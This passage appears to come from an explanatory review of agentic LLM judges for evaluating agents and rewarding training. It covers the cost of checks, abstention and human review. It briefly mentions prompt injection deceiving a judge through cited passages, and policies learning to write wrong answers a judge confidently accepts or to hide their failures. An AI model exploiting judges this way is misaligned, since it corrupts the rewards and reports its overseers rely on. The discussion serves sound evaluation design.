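Developers shouldn't rely on the judge to recognize every such instruction. You et al. recommend limiting its permissions, setting explicit rules for when it must stop, and handing off cases it can't safely resolve. Ordinary programs can also do some of the checking. In Sauron, a program compares exact values with the source, so it detects a mismatch between $250 and $200 even if an instruction deceives the language model. Claims that need interpretation go to another language model, which an instruction in the cited passage might also deceive.

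### When a check is worth its cost

Let L be the loss from a wrong verdict and c the full cost of a check. If checking lowers the error rate from 18 to 5 percent, it prevents 0.13 errors per case on average, so it pays when

0.13 × L > c

If a wrong verdict costs $10, a check is worth up to $1.30, provided false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful. If they aren't, a developer has to calculate the loss from each separately.

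Sanayei and colleagues report what judging cost with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. Sauron judged 2,586 criteria for about $298, or 11.5 cents each. Autorubric, a static judge that saw only the agent's final response, cost 2.9 cents per criterion. Sauron disagreed with people on 2.5 percent of the criteria, while Autorubric's published scores imply that it was wrong on roughly a quarter. The extra 8.6 cents per criterion prevented at least one error for every five criteria, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about 43 cents.

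Checking can be cheaper than giving a static judge the full log. In the tests with planted faults, Autorubric with the full log cost 26 cents per run, while Sauron, which retrieved only the parts it needed, cost 21 cents. Autorubric was also less accurate, flagging 84 percent of faulty runs and 13 percent of sound ones. But it was faster, taking 14 seconds per run compared with Sauron's 30. Checking takes longer when each check depends on the result of the last, and in reinforcement learning a whole batch may have to wait for its slowest verdict.

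A judge can save more by checking only the cases it is unsure about. Suppose it has 1,000 cases, a check costs $1 and a wrong verdict costs $10. Suppose also that the least certain 30 percent of cases contain 70 percent of the errors, and that checking removes 13 in 18 errors in every group.

| Cases checked | Wrong verdicts | Loss from errors | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,800 |
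| All | 50 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| The least certain 30% | 89 | $890 | $300 | $1,190 |
| A random 30% | 141 | $1,410 | $300 | $1,710 |

Checking only the least certain cases saves $700 on checks compared with checking everything, but it allows 39 more errors, which cost $390, so the net saving is $310. Under the same assumptions, checking everything is best when a check costs less than about 6 percent of the loss from an error, and checking nothing is best when a check costs more than about 30 percent of that loss.

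The saving depends on how well the judge identifies uncertain cases. If its confidence doesn't predict its accuracy, using it to decide which cases to check does no better than the random choice in the last row, which is worse than checking everything. Confidence can also become misleading during training, because the policy may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts with high confidence. Checking a few confident cases at random would help detect this.

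Some checks also change what they inspect. Opening an email can mark it as read, and testing a purchase form can place an order. The expected damage should be included in c. A 1 percent chance of a $200 mistake adds $2 to the cost of each check, which alone exceeds the $1.30 limit. A judge should therefore start with checks that only read, and use a copy of the machine for anything riskier. But a copy doesn't protect systems outside the machine, such as a shop that receives the test order.

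### Questions with nothing to check

People disagreed with Sauron on 65 criteria, and in all but three cases the dispute was about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. In 34 of them, Sauron marked a criterion as unmet because of its literal wording or one small part of it, while people considered it met overall. Searching the log further would not have settled these cases. The judge needs to know what the user or developer meant, and should ask if it can. Otherwise, it can judge the work under each reasonable reading and give a firm verdict only when the results agree.

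Questions of taste may have no correct answer, but a developer can still measure people's preferences. If 55 percent of readers prefer one of two poems, the judge should predict that share, as a Bradley-Terry model does, instead of marking the other poem as wrong.

A judge must give its verdict on a forecast about the next decade before the outcome is known. It can check the figures behind the forecast and whether the conclusion follows from them. It should report this as a check of the reasoning, since a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong. Developers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known, though one outcome is little evidence of whether a 70 percent probability was right.

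### Abstention and human review

For cases like these, a judge needs a way to report that it can't decide. Sauron doesn't have one, and it marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget, so a developer can't tell from the result whether the judge found a failure or didn't finish checking.

A judge that has the option to abstain may not use it well. In the easier of Pavlíček and colleagues' two tests, their system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that annotators had judged true or false, although the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. Rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts caused 18 of those 33 abstentions. One rule, which looked for reported speech, wrongly treated "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue that goes to states. When the system had all of Wikipedia to search, it abstained too rarely, giving firm verdicts on 48 of 65 claims that annotators had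 marked as lacking evidence. Some of those verdicts may be right, since annotators can miss evidence.

In training, a developer also has to decide what reward an undecided case should get. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, train models that generate videos of robots at work. Their judge scores task completion (T), physical plausibility (P) and image quality (V), and combines them as

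(0.70T + 0.20P + 0.10V) × (0.5 + 0.5P)

A clear, plausible video in which the robot fails has T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, so it would earn 0.3. A final rule prevents this by giving zero when the robot fails or the judge can't verify an essential part of the action. If the judge itself malfunctions, such as when a required tool fails, the developers retry the evaluation or leave the video out of training, because a zero would penalize the policy for the judge's error.

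With this rule, the number of bad videos that received a positive reward fell from 48 to 0 out of 60, and the number of videos with real progress that received zero fell from 3 to 0 out of 20. Before the developers added the rule, motion tracking and two other kinds of review had raised the number of wrongly rewarded videos from 35 to 48. However, a program rather than people supplied the labels, and the developers had used the same videos while designing the judge. Only three of the 60 bad videos had outcomes that couldn't be seen, so the test provides little evidence about how to reward unverifiable work.

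Scoring unverifiable work as zero encourages the policy to leave evidence, which is useful when it can easily do so. It also penalizes good work that leaves no evidence, and can lead to the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe. Leaving such cases out of training avoids that penalty, but it lets the policy escape a low score by hiding its failures. The better choice depends on whether the policy could have made its work visible.

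Sometimes it is the policy that should abstain, as with the legal questions Franzone and colleagues studied. When they trained a reward model on suitable pairs of good and bad answers, its largest gain on their general test was in preferring justified refusals. Differences in length between the paired answers could distort what the model learned, so they also balanced the lengths. Their best version gained 25.6 points on the legal benchmark.

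When a judge can't decide, it can send the case to a person, who may know what the user wanted or have access to records that the judge lacks. But a person who sees only the log or footage the judge saw will lack the same evidence. The judge should therefore pass on what it checked, what it found and what remains open, and the reviewer should be able to make further checks. Because human time is expensive, review is most worthwhile when the judge is unsure and an error would have serious consequences.

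Accuracy alone is also not enough to evaluate a judge that can abstain. A judge that decides only the easiest tenth of its cases might be right on nearly all of them and still be of little use. You et al. therefore recommend reporting the share of cases a judge decides along with its accuracy.
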